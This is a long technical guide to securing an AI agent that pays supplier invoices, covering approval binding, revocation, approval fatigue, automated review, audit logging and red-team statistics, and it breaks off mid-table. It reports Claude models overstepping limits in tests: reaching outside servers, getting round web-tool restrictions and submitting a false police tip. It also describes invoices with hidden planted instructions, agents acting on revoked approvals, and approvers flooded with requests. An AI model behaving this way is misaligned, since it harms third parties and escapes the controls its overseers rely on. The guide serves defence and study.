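Real products have often run actions that didn't match what was approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security advisories about flaws that the makers of OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered the action that ran. For example, one product accepted approval of a command in one directory as permission to run it in another. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

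Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the review included only flaws of this type, so the counts cannot show how common such flaws are or which product is safest. Most of the failures came from approvals that left something out, so a reasonable first check is to compare the fields of an approval with everything that affects the payment.

The service must also find a single approval that passes every check. Suppose the manager approves the payment under version 7 of the order. The order changes to version 8, and the manager approves the payment again but then revokes the second approval. If the code checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval names the current version, the first approval passes one check and the second passes the other, so the service pays without a valid approval for version 8.

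In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues compared ten agent runtimes, which are software libraries that developers use to build a harness, and ran test programs against nine of them. The table lists the eight approval mechanisms for which they could measure whether the action that ran exactly matched the one approved.

| Runtime and version | Exact matching | Single use | Limit on pending requests |
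|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Partial | None |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Partial | None |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Partial | None |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Partial | None |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Partial | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, tool-call hook | Fail | Pass | Not tested |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable | None |

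A runtime fails on exact matching if the action can be changed after approval by the program that resumes the paused run, a later hook, or an edited message history. Google ADK resisted these changes, but anyone who can write to its stored sessions can still change the action. "Partial" under single use means that the approval works a second time if someone restores an earlier saved state of the run.

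The researchers assessed the other properties by reading code and documentation:

- Independence: wherever a runtime has an approval mechanism, it runs within the agent's reach.
- Display: developers generally have to build the approval screen themselves. OpenClaw, which the researchers reviewed without running, is the only one that supplies a card with protections against misleading text.
- Proof: no runtime produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify.

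The tenth runtime, smolagents, has no approval mechanism. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor were not part of the comparison.

These results describe the default behaviour, and developers can close several of the gaps themselves. They should test the exact version they use, because a published report listed Agno as vulnerable up to version 3.0.9, but the researchers reproduced the flaw in 3.1.3. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which were designed specifically to bind approvals to actions, did reject altered actions. The invoice company depends less on its runtime because its payment service checks that the action matches the approval.

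### Why a single-use token does not prevent a second payment

Suppose the service pays the 4,200 euros, but its reply to the harness gets lost. The call times out, and the agent cannot tell whether the supplier has the money. The agent proposes the payment again, receives a new token with a new one-time number, and the service pays again. The company has now made two payments from one approval, even though each token worked only once.

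Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat a request in this way. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. The agents requested the same action again in 39.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost confirmation, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous result and 24 per cent after a delegation or restart. A system that tracked only used tokens issued a new token every time.

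The remedy is to count uses of the manager's decision instead of uses of a token. Xu, Fan and colleagues keep a permanent ledger in which each authorisation consists of the action, the confirmation and the number of executions allowed, *b*. The ledger has to ensure that

payments made ≤ payments started ≤ permissions issued ≤ *b*

With *b* = 1, a repeated request returns the existing record and creates no new permission. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the service contacts the bank, and to "committed" once the bank confirms. Only one request can move the record to "prepared", even if several arrive together.

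If the bank doesn't respond, the record has to stay at "prepared", because the money may already have gone. The service then repeats the request with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise the repeat and return the first result without paying again. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at different points, this design produced no duplicate effects, except when the receiving service ignored the key. If the company's bank doesn't support such keys, a person has to check the bank account before anyone retries.

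The ledger doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the agent asks the manager to approve the same invoice again and the manager does, because the second click counts as a new confirmation. The payment service therefore needs a separate limit of one payment per invoice, however many approvals exist, and the approval page should warn the manager when an earlier request is still unresolved.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) separate the two checks in the same way in *Agenra*. In their policy language, a quota sets how often a task may perform an action, and a permit records the approval of one exact call. When they raised the report-sending quota from one to two, a second report went out with its own new approval.

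They also prove a theorem about permits. Every protected call has passed the ordinary policy and used up an unused permit, issued earlier in the same task for exactly that operation and those arguments. Each permit leads to at most one call. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- only trusted code issues permits;
- approved values cannot change afterwards;
- the comparison is exact;
- every protected call goes through the checker;
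- the checker handles one call at a time.

A second route to the bank would break the fourth assumption, and two copies of the payment service without a shared lock would break the fifth. The theorem covers calls, not their outcomes, so it doesn't prove that the bank paid only once. Agenra uses up the permit before the call, so a failed call needs a new approval. For payments, retrying with the same idempotency key is better because the manager doesn't have to approve the payment again after every network fault.

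### Freshness and revocation

An expiry time limits how long an approval lasts, but it cannot detect a change that happens before then. The record therefore includes the state *s*, and the timing of the check matters. Suppose the service checks the approval, the manager revokes it a tenth of a second later, and the service then pays. The payment goes through without a valid approval, even though the check was correct when it ran.

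To prevent this, the service has to check the approval and the state in the same indivisible operation that makes the payment final. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorisation. The database then puts the revocation and the payment in order, so the payment fails if the revocation comes first, and otherwise the service tells the manager that the revocation was too late. The accompanying machine-checked proofs assume that the policy lists every relevant fact. If *s* omits the order's status, the service will pay a cancelled order even if it runs the check at commit time.

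The check is harder if a separate service holds the approvals. That service can issue a short-lived reservation for the exact payment, and the payment service uses up the reservation as it pays. However, revoking the approval does not cancel an existing reservation. If reservations last 60 seconds and each service's clock may be off by one second, a payment could still go through up to 62 seconds after the reservation was issued. The company can avoid this delay in revocation by keeping approvals in the payment service's own database.

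Agents do not reliably notice when an approval has been revoked. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held, then changed the approval or one of the conditions during the task. Without a notice of the change, the models mostly went ahead, even when their tools could have revealed it. With a notice, unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 1 in 36 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 30 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only from 34 to 10 for Gemma 4 31B. When the receiving service checked the approval and conditions itself, no unauthorised change went through, as the design guarantees. A notice is still useful because an informed agent can stop or look for a permitted alternative.

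The tester should add a pause to the test copy of the payment service, just before the final operation, and revoke the approval during the pause. The payment must fail. Repeating the test, but cancelling the order during the pause instead of revoking the approval, shows whether the service also rereads the order's state.

### Approval fatigue

These checks protect the manager's decision, but the manager may have approved the payment out of habit, without reading it. NIST compares this "consent fatigue" to attacks in which a criminal keeps sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one.

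Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces such prompts, so a manager responsible for real money may do better. These caveats do less to explain the decline during the session.

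In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But developers quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A company therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that it can make a permission permanent.

Many users stop reviewing the agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 incident reports to user review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

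*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each prompt uses up. It isn't a study of people, but it explains why asking about more actions can reduce safety. In a similar simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions when the agent never asked for approval, 35 per cent when it asked about everything, and 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of these policies depends on how quickly the simulated person tires, which the researchers had to assume.

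A cap on pending requests also helps, but not enough. An agent that flooded a simulated approver with requests obtained an approval in every trial without limits and in 45 to 60 per cent of trials with limits.

### Approving a plan in advance

Approving several actions together can reduce the number of prompts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as a possible remedy. The invoice agent could list the day's 12 payments that need approval, with the account, amount and order for each. The manager would review the list once instead of answering 12 prompts. The service would still create a separate bound approval for each payment, so the checks would be just as strict.

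People may also read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, although plans may contain more to object to. A plan can also reveal a problem that no single line shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action permissible by itself can complete something the user has forbidden. The manager's page should therefore show totals for each supplier and order as well as the separate payments.

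A plan becomes riskier when it contains ranges instead of exact actions, such as "pay this supplier up to 6,000 euros, three times this week". ASU allows such permissions, but only the amount and some free text may vary, within limits, and the recipient must stay the same. In simulations of an attack that tried to reuse such a permission for another recipient, offering these permissions cut the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero when the approver was attentive. When the approver was careless, the rate rose from 30 to 70 per cent, because one click also approved later actions.

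Another problem is that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. "Always allow" is the extreme case. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says it reduces fatigue but silently widens what the system trusts. For payments, the company should approve exact lists.

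### Automated review of routine steps

A second model can review steps that people would otherwise approve without checking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for OpenAI's coding agent in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. It reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, and sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of actions in which the agent overstepped its task and 99.3 per cent of those caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security and that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

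Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. It may miss a larger share of less obvious ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the reviewer did not monitor file edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

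The evidence supports automated review for frequent steps that are easy to reverse, where the realistic alternative is a tired person or no review. It doesn't support letting a model approve the 4,200-euro payment, because an attacker can keep trying until the model misses an attempt.

### Which actions need a person

A person should approve or reject an action when all three of these conditions hold: ordinary code cannot tell whether the action is right, a mistake would be irreversible or cost more than a named manager has agreed to risk, and the person can find out something that the code cannot. The rule gives these results for the invoice company.

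| Proposed action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Look up the supplier on the current invoice | Code |
| Pay 3,200 euros against an open order, to an account the company has paid before | Code |
| Pay an account that is not on the supplier's record | Code refuses, and nobody can approve it |
| File an invoice under a category that a clerk can change later | Automated review |
| Make the first payment to a changed account | A person, who calls the supplier on a number recorded before the change |
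| Pay more than 5,000 euros | A person, who checks the order and the delivery |
| Send an email that might promise a contract | A person |

The phone call is essential for the first payment to a changed account. If a fraudster has persuaded the company to edit the supplier's record, the approval page will correctly show the fraudulent account, and every check in this section will pass. A manager who only compares the page with the record is repeating a check the code has already done.

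The 5,000-euro limit has to apply to the total paid on each invoice, or the agent could pay an 8,000-euro invoice in two 4,000-euro payments without asking for approval. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a limit on the total stopped every attempt to split a payment, and every attempt succeeded without it.

The company can measure how well its managers review payments by occasionally adding an incorrect payment to the approval queue. The service blocks this payment even if a manager approves it. If managers approve many of these incorrect payments, the company should send them fewer requests or stop counting their approval as a control when it calculates the blast radius.

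## What must the audit record be able to prove?

Six months after the agent pays 3,200 euros for pipe fittings, an auditor may ask how the payment came about. By then the tokens have expired, the harness is several versions newer, and the clerk who started the task may have left, so the company can prove only what its audit record still shows.

### From an investigator's questions to fields

An investigator has six questions about any action. Most items on OpenAI's published list of the minimum to collect correspond to these questions.

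| Question | Fields for the invoice agent | Nearest item on OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the work? | Principal, task, limits of the task | Initiating principal, agent identity and task |
| Which agent and version acted? | Release of the harness, running copy, model, tool digests | The same item, which does not mention versions |
| What did it read? | Reference to each input, with its version and a fingerprint | Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content reduced |
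| What did it propose? | Tool, exact arguments, origin of each argument | Tool action and destination |
| Which rule or person allowed it? | Rule and its version, result, identifier of any approval | Approvals and enforcement decisions |
| What changed? | Ledger entry, bank's confirmation, new state of the order | Result and material effect |

The company needs the versions to tell whether a bad payment came before or after a faulty update. It needs the origins because a fraudulent proposal and a correct one may differ only in where the account number came from. OpenAI's list also includes correlation with existing security logs. The company can do most of this correlation by putting the same task identifier in every log.

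OpenAI advises showing responders the attempt, the policy decision and the downstream effect together. Responders could not tell from an entry that reads "payment failed" whether a rule blocked the payment, the bank rejected it, or the bank paid but its reply got lost.

### One payment and one refused attempt

Suppose the invoice for pipe fittings contains hidden text with a fraudster's account. The table merges entries from three logs for that task.

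| No. | Time | Logged by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Authorisation server | Clerk 207 starts task T for the invoice agent: one order, one supplier, at most 3,200.00 euros |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | Harness | Release 31 starts as running copy W; model name as the provider reports it; four tool digests; rule set 12 |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Harness | Model receives email E and its attachment, by reference and fingerprint |
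| 4 | 09:14:07 | Harness | Model receives the supplier's record, version 7 |
| 5 | 09:14:09 | Harness | Model receives the delivery reply, which names a warehouse record |
| 6 | 09:14:12 | Harness | Call C1 proposed: 3,200.00 euros to the account ending 41; origin of the account, email E |
| 7 | 09:14:12 | Harness | C1 refused under the rule on account origins; nothing sent |
| 8 | 09:14:15 | Harness | Call C2 proposed: 3,200.00 euros to the account ending 08; origin, supplier's record, version 7 |
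| 9 | 09:14:15 | Harness | C2 allowed; no approval required, because the amount is under the limit and the account is not new |
| 10 | 09:14:16 | Authorisation server | Payment token issued to W for task T |
| 11 | 09:14:16 | Payment service | C2 accepted after checks on the order, account and delivery record; ledger entry L opened |
| 12 | 09:14:19 | Payment service | Bank confirms 3,200.00 euros; L completed; order closed |

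Entry 9 records that no approval was needed. If the harness left that field empty, an investigator could not tell whether the payment needed no approval or its approval was missing. Clocks on different servers disagree, so timestamps alone may put the entries in the wrong order. The payment service therefore repeats the identifier C2.

### Hash-chained logs

Someone who can edit the log could change entry 7 to hide the attack, or delete it. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

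*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. Changing entry 7 changes *h*₇, which changes *h*₈ and every hash after it. But an intruder who controls the file can recompute those hashes, so the log also sends its latest hash, for example once a minute, to a store where neither the agent nor the log's administrators can write. A rebuilt chain will not match the hash in that store.

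| What someone does | Chain alone | Chain with the latest hash stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or removes an entry in the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Changes an entry and recomputes all later hashes | Missed | Detected |
| Deletes the newest entries | Missed | Detected, if the stored hash covers any of them |
| Rewrites entries made since the last stored hash | Missed | Missed |
| Acts without creating an entry | Missed | Missed |
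| Writes a false entry in the first place | Missed | Missed |

Booth and colleagues asked industry how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". A hash chain reveals tampering but cannot prevent it or restore the lost text, so the company also needs a second copy of the log.

Some events go unlogged because of faults, such as a full log disk. The payment service can prevent this by writing its log entry before it contacts the bank and refusing to pay if the log does not accept the entry. A log failure then stops payments, just as an outage of the authorisation server does if the service checks every token there.

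Hashing does not help with the last row of the table. If a compromised harness records the fraudster's account as coming from the supplier's record, the hash chain will preserve the false entry.

### Why the enforcement point and the service should both log

A second log can expose false or missing entries in the first if the component that writes the first log cannot influence the one that keeps the second. According to OpenAI, an access gateway can show what the agent attempted and with what authority, logs from the machine show the state of the agent and its workload at that moment, and the harness's log can help explain the action's purpose and identify the credentials used.

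For payments, the company can compare the logs automatically every day. A ledger entry without a matching proposal means that someone has made a payment without going through the harness, or that the harness failed to log the proposal. A proposal that the harness recorded as paid but is missing from the ledger points to a lost request or a false entry in the harness's log. The bank statement is a third record, from an organisation that has no part in running the agent.

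The comparison can't detect a refusal missing from the harness's log. A request refused at the harness, such as entry 7, never reaches the payment service, so a compromised harness could omit the refusal without creating a mismatch. The company may miss that an attack took place, but no money has moved. The logs also have to be independent in practice, because an administrator who can edit both can make them agree.

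### The October 2026 incidents

AI companies have had to reconstruct their own agents' actions from stored records, with mixed results. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

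On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website while making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

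The transcript had existed all along. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing its run records in July, but started with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access and only later reviewed tests on live websites. A complete log therefore does not shorten the delay unless a person or program reviews the right part of it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that once Anthropic alerted the police, they found the tip in the website's files and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The transcript could show that Claude submitted the form but not what happened to the tip, and the police could not tell from their record that a machine had written it.

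The stored instructions also showed the investigator which rule had allowed the action. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Without a copy of the instructions as they stood in July, an investigator might have concluded that the model had violated them.

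A search can miss records that nobody has altered or deleted, as an earlier investigation shows. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission in August and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

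In all four cases, the test's instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A log that copied the intended setting would have contained a false entry, even though nobody had forged it. The invoice company should therefore record the connections its network actually carries and use that record to choose which tasks to investigate.

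After the October findings, Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some tests offline or ended them, and began removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. Its new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Checking the tools against known cases is sensible, but success there is weak evidence that they will stop new ones.

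US officials announced on 9 October that AI companies must now notify parties affected by security incidents involving their models (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*). A company can notify the right people only if its audit record includes the destination of every action.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

The invoice agent's own explanation is not reliable evidence of why it proposed the account ending 41. If an investigator asks, the model will probably give a fluent answer, perhaps that the supplier had announced a change of bank. But the model writes that answer after the event, from whatever it is given to read, and the hidden text in the invoice may influence the answer just as it influenced the proposal. Reasoning that the model wrote before the call is closer to the event, but it may not name the real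 cause either.

Anthropic likewise cautions that its own models' explanations of their actions cannot reliably establish their motives, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). It concluded from the transcript of the police tip that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

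The company can get better evidence of cause by rerunning the task in a test copy, several times with the hidden text and several times without it. If the model proposes the fraudster's account only when the text is present, the text very likely caused the proposal. To make these reruns possible, the record has to preserve the exact context, model version and settings. The provider also has to still offer the same model, which the company cannot count on.

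The harness may still log the model's explanation, because it can help people decide what to test. But the harness should label that field as model output, so that nobody later takes "bank change verified" to mean that a person or a rule verified the change.

### References, redaction and retention

Rerunning a task is easiest if the company stores everything the model read. For the invoice agent, this would put other people's correspondence, names and bank details in a log that several departments can search. OpenAI says prompts and context can help explain an action but may also create privacy obligations. It recommends keeping references and data about each decision, while limiting and protecting the content itself.

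Entry 3 follows this advice. The log contains a reference to the email and its fingerprint, and the text is kept in a separate encrypted store with stricter access. The store must hold the exact text that reached the model, because someone may later edit or delete the original in the mailbox.

An ordinary hash protects short data poorly. A German bank account number has ten digits, so anyone who knows the bank can hash all ten billion possibilities on a graphics card in under a minute to find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing and storing that value with the encrypted text. To erase the text, it destroys the random value and the decryption key. The log's hash chain still verifies because it covers only the hash of the text.

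The company has to redact an entry before adding it to the chain, because removing anything afterwards looks like tampering. Redaction can also destroy evidence. A program that keeps only the supplier, date and amount from each invoice would discard the hidden white text that misled the model. The company should therefore redact the searchable log heavily and leave the encrypted copy complete.

Deciding how long to keep that copy is harder. The longer it exists, the more a thief could take, but agents' mistakes can go unnoticed for months. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it could still have found the police tip, but not the January incident it identified in August. The company deploying the agent might keep the encrypted text for a year and the decision entries for as long as accounting law requires it to keep the payment records.

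People who review the logs need limits too. An agent that helps them will read hostile invoices, so it should have no tool that sends anything out.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (roughly, those who develop the system or market it under their own name) and deployers (those who use it) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

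These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

| High-risk systems | Examples | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, and their safety components | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

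The dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that they apply to deployers as well as providers. A system already in service before the date that applies to it falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

Annex III does not list paying supplier invoices, so the invoice agent probably has no logging duty under the Act. That would change if the company extended the agent to screen job applicants. Even then, Article 12 mostly states what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, rather than which fields they must contain. A high-risk system could plausibly comply without a hash chain or a second log. Keeping logs for six months would also have been too short for Anthropic's January incident.

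### The reconstruction test

The audit record meets the acceptance criterion if someone outside the team can reconstruct the agent's actions from the logs alone within a time limit. This could be an internal auditor who has never worked on the invoice agent. The auditor gets read access to the logs and a written guide to the fields, but may not ask the developers anything.

The team first runs a test copy on a week of past invoices. A tester adds attacks and faults, and keeps a sealed list of what happened. The auditor then receives 20 cases: ten payments from the test bank's statement, five refused attempts and five faults. The payments must come from the bank statement because a sample taken from the log can't include a payment missing from it.

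The auditor has 15 minutes per case to answer the six questions. The limit is short because responders need the same answers during an attack to know which task to stop and which credentials to revoke. The answers must match the sealed list. If an entry is missing or two logs conflict, the auditor must report that, and a plausible guess counts as a failure.

The five faults, with some further checks on the log itself, might be as follows.

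| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Pays through the test service without the harness | The auditor reports a payment with no proposal |
| False entry | Makes the harness record a different amount from the one it sends | The auditor reports that the two logs conflict |
| Deleted entry | Removes one refusal from the middle of a log | Verification fails, and the auditor reports the gap |
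| Rebuilt chain | Changes an old entry and recomputes all later hashes | Verification against the stored hash fails |
| Lost reply | Drops the bank's confirmation | The auditor reports the outcome as unknown until the bank statement settles it |
| Write access | Tries to alter an entry with the harness's credentials | Refusal |
| Log failure | Disconnects the log, then requests a payment | No payment until the log is back |
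| Erasure | Destroys the key to one task's stored text | The text is unreadable, and the chain still verifies |

The test covers what happened, but finding out why can take far longer. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and may question employees, who are free to share confidential information. The invoice company cannot expect such a thorough investigation of every odd payment, but it can expect to learn from the logs within minutes whether money moved, where it went and who allowed it.

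If the auditor fails because the record is missing a field, the team adds the field and repeats the test with new cases. The repeat preferably uses a different auditor, since the first has already learned how the agent works.

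## How much red-team evidence is enough?

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could do. For the invoice agent, this mostly means sending hostile invoices to a test copy and checking whether money moves. If 300 such invoices all fail, the company has good evidence that similar invoices rarely succeed, but much weaker evidence about a fraudster who studies each failure and tries something new. How much testing is enough therefore depends on what the company wants to claim, and on which controls would still stop a payment after an invoice has misled the model.

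### What a test has to state

"The agent resisted 99 per cent of attacks" means little unless the reader knows which version the testers attacked, how hard they tried and what they counted as a successful attack. A full statement for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Harness release 31, rule set 12, four tool digests, the model's name and settings; all production controls on |
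| Attacker's access | Can email any invoice; cannot change supplier records |
| Attacker's knowledge | Has read the tool descriptions and payment rules; sees whether money arrives, but not the model's reasoning |
| Tries | Up to 200 emails for each goal, with changes between them |
| Success | Test money goes to an account that is not on the supplier's record, or leaves without an open order |
| Judge | The test bank's statement |
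| Normal work | Share of 500 past invoices that the agent settles correctly |
| False refusals | Share of the legitimate payments among them that a control blocks |

The attacker in *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for agents, is a good model for red-team tests. The attacker receives the user's request, the attack's goal, the tool list and a description of the defence. It may run the agent up to 200 times per task, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether an attack succeeded. *RATION* also warns that the rival defences in its comparison did not face attacks optimised against them, so their results may look better than they should.

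What the attacker knows can change a red-team result considerably. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which language models attacked other language models. One attacker failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios when it could not see the target's reasoning, and succeeded in 8 when it could.

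The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the stated effect. Many studies instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeded. That figure can be far higher for the same system, so a tester has to say which figure they are reporting.

### Proposed calls and completed payments

Suppose a hostile invoice leads the model to propose a payment to a fraudster, and the harness refuses the call. The attack produced an attempted action but no completed effect. The tester should report both counts, for example 12 fraudulent proposals and no payments from 300 emails. Reporting only the payments would hide how often the company depends on its controls.

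Published studies define a successful attack differently. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful as soon as the model proposes a specified tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the attack succeeds if an agent booking a chemistry lesson proposes recording somebody's blood pressure. The researchers chose harmless calls because a model that recognises a bank transfer as dangerous may refuse it without being any better at ignoring planted instructions. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model, so their results describe what a model proposes, and a deployed system might stop many of those calls.

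*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's final answer, the state of a sandbox, or both. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which entrants tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing. The invoice company should count a fraudulent payment as a successful attack whether or not a clerk notices it, because the payment costs the same either way.

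A model's score also depends on the system around it and the type of work it does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had an attack success rate of 3.7 per cent without extra safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with them. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

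A model can recognise an attack when asked about it and still follow it while doing a task, so red-team tests need to give the model a task. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both ways. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. OpenAI advises testing with harmful instructions embedded in otherwise useful material, and following the attack through to the system it would affect. For the invoice agent, this means putting the instructions in realistic invoices and connecting the agent to a test banking system.

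### What a clean result can show

Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A team needs 299 trials with no successful attacks to support the claim that the true attack success rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, fewer than 5 in 100 tests of that size would have no successful attacks. If one attack succeeds, the team needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

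A low rate per attempt may still be too high, as with the monitor that missed 1 per cent of fraudulent requests. Over *k* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.5 per cent and *k* at 200, this is 63 per cent. The next table combines the two formulas. Its last column assumes that the true rate equals the bound.

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
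|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% | Over 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 87% |
| 720 | 0.4% | 56% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

Few companies will run 11,700 trials before each release. It is cheaper to rely on the payment service's account check. With that check, 200 misleading emails can cause at most 200 refused payments. Repeating the same request adds little when testing the check, so testers should try different requests.

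Real attempts are rarely independent. At a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts that more than 99 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface would succeed within 25 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Attacks probably failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, a difference that an average rate does not show.

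Teams can also invalidate the calculation by testing until they pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. If a team makes 14 trivial changes and runs a fresh test after each, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one version passes. The team should therefore keep the results of every run, including the failures.

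### The August 2026 test of auto mode

Anthropic published a prominent clean result when it made auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, the default. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The test covered Claude Code 2.1.205 and OpenAI's Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July.

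| Models and product | Attacks that succeeded with automated review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
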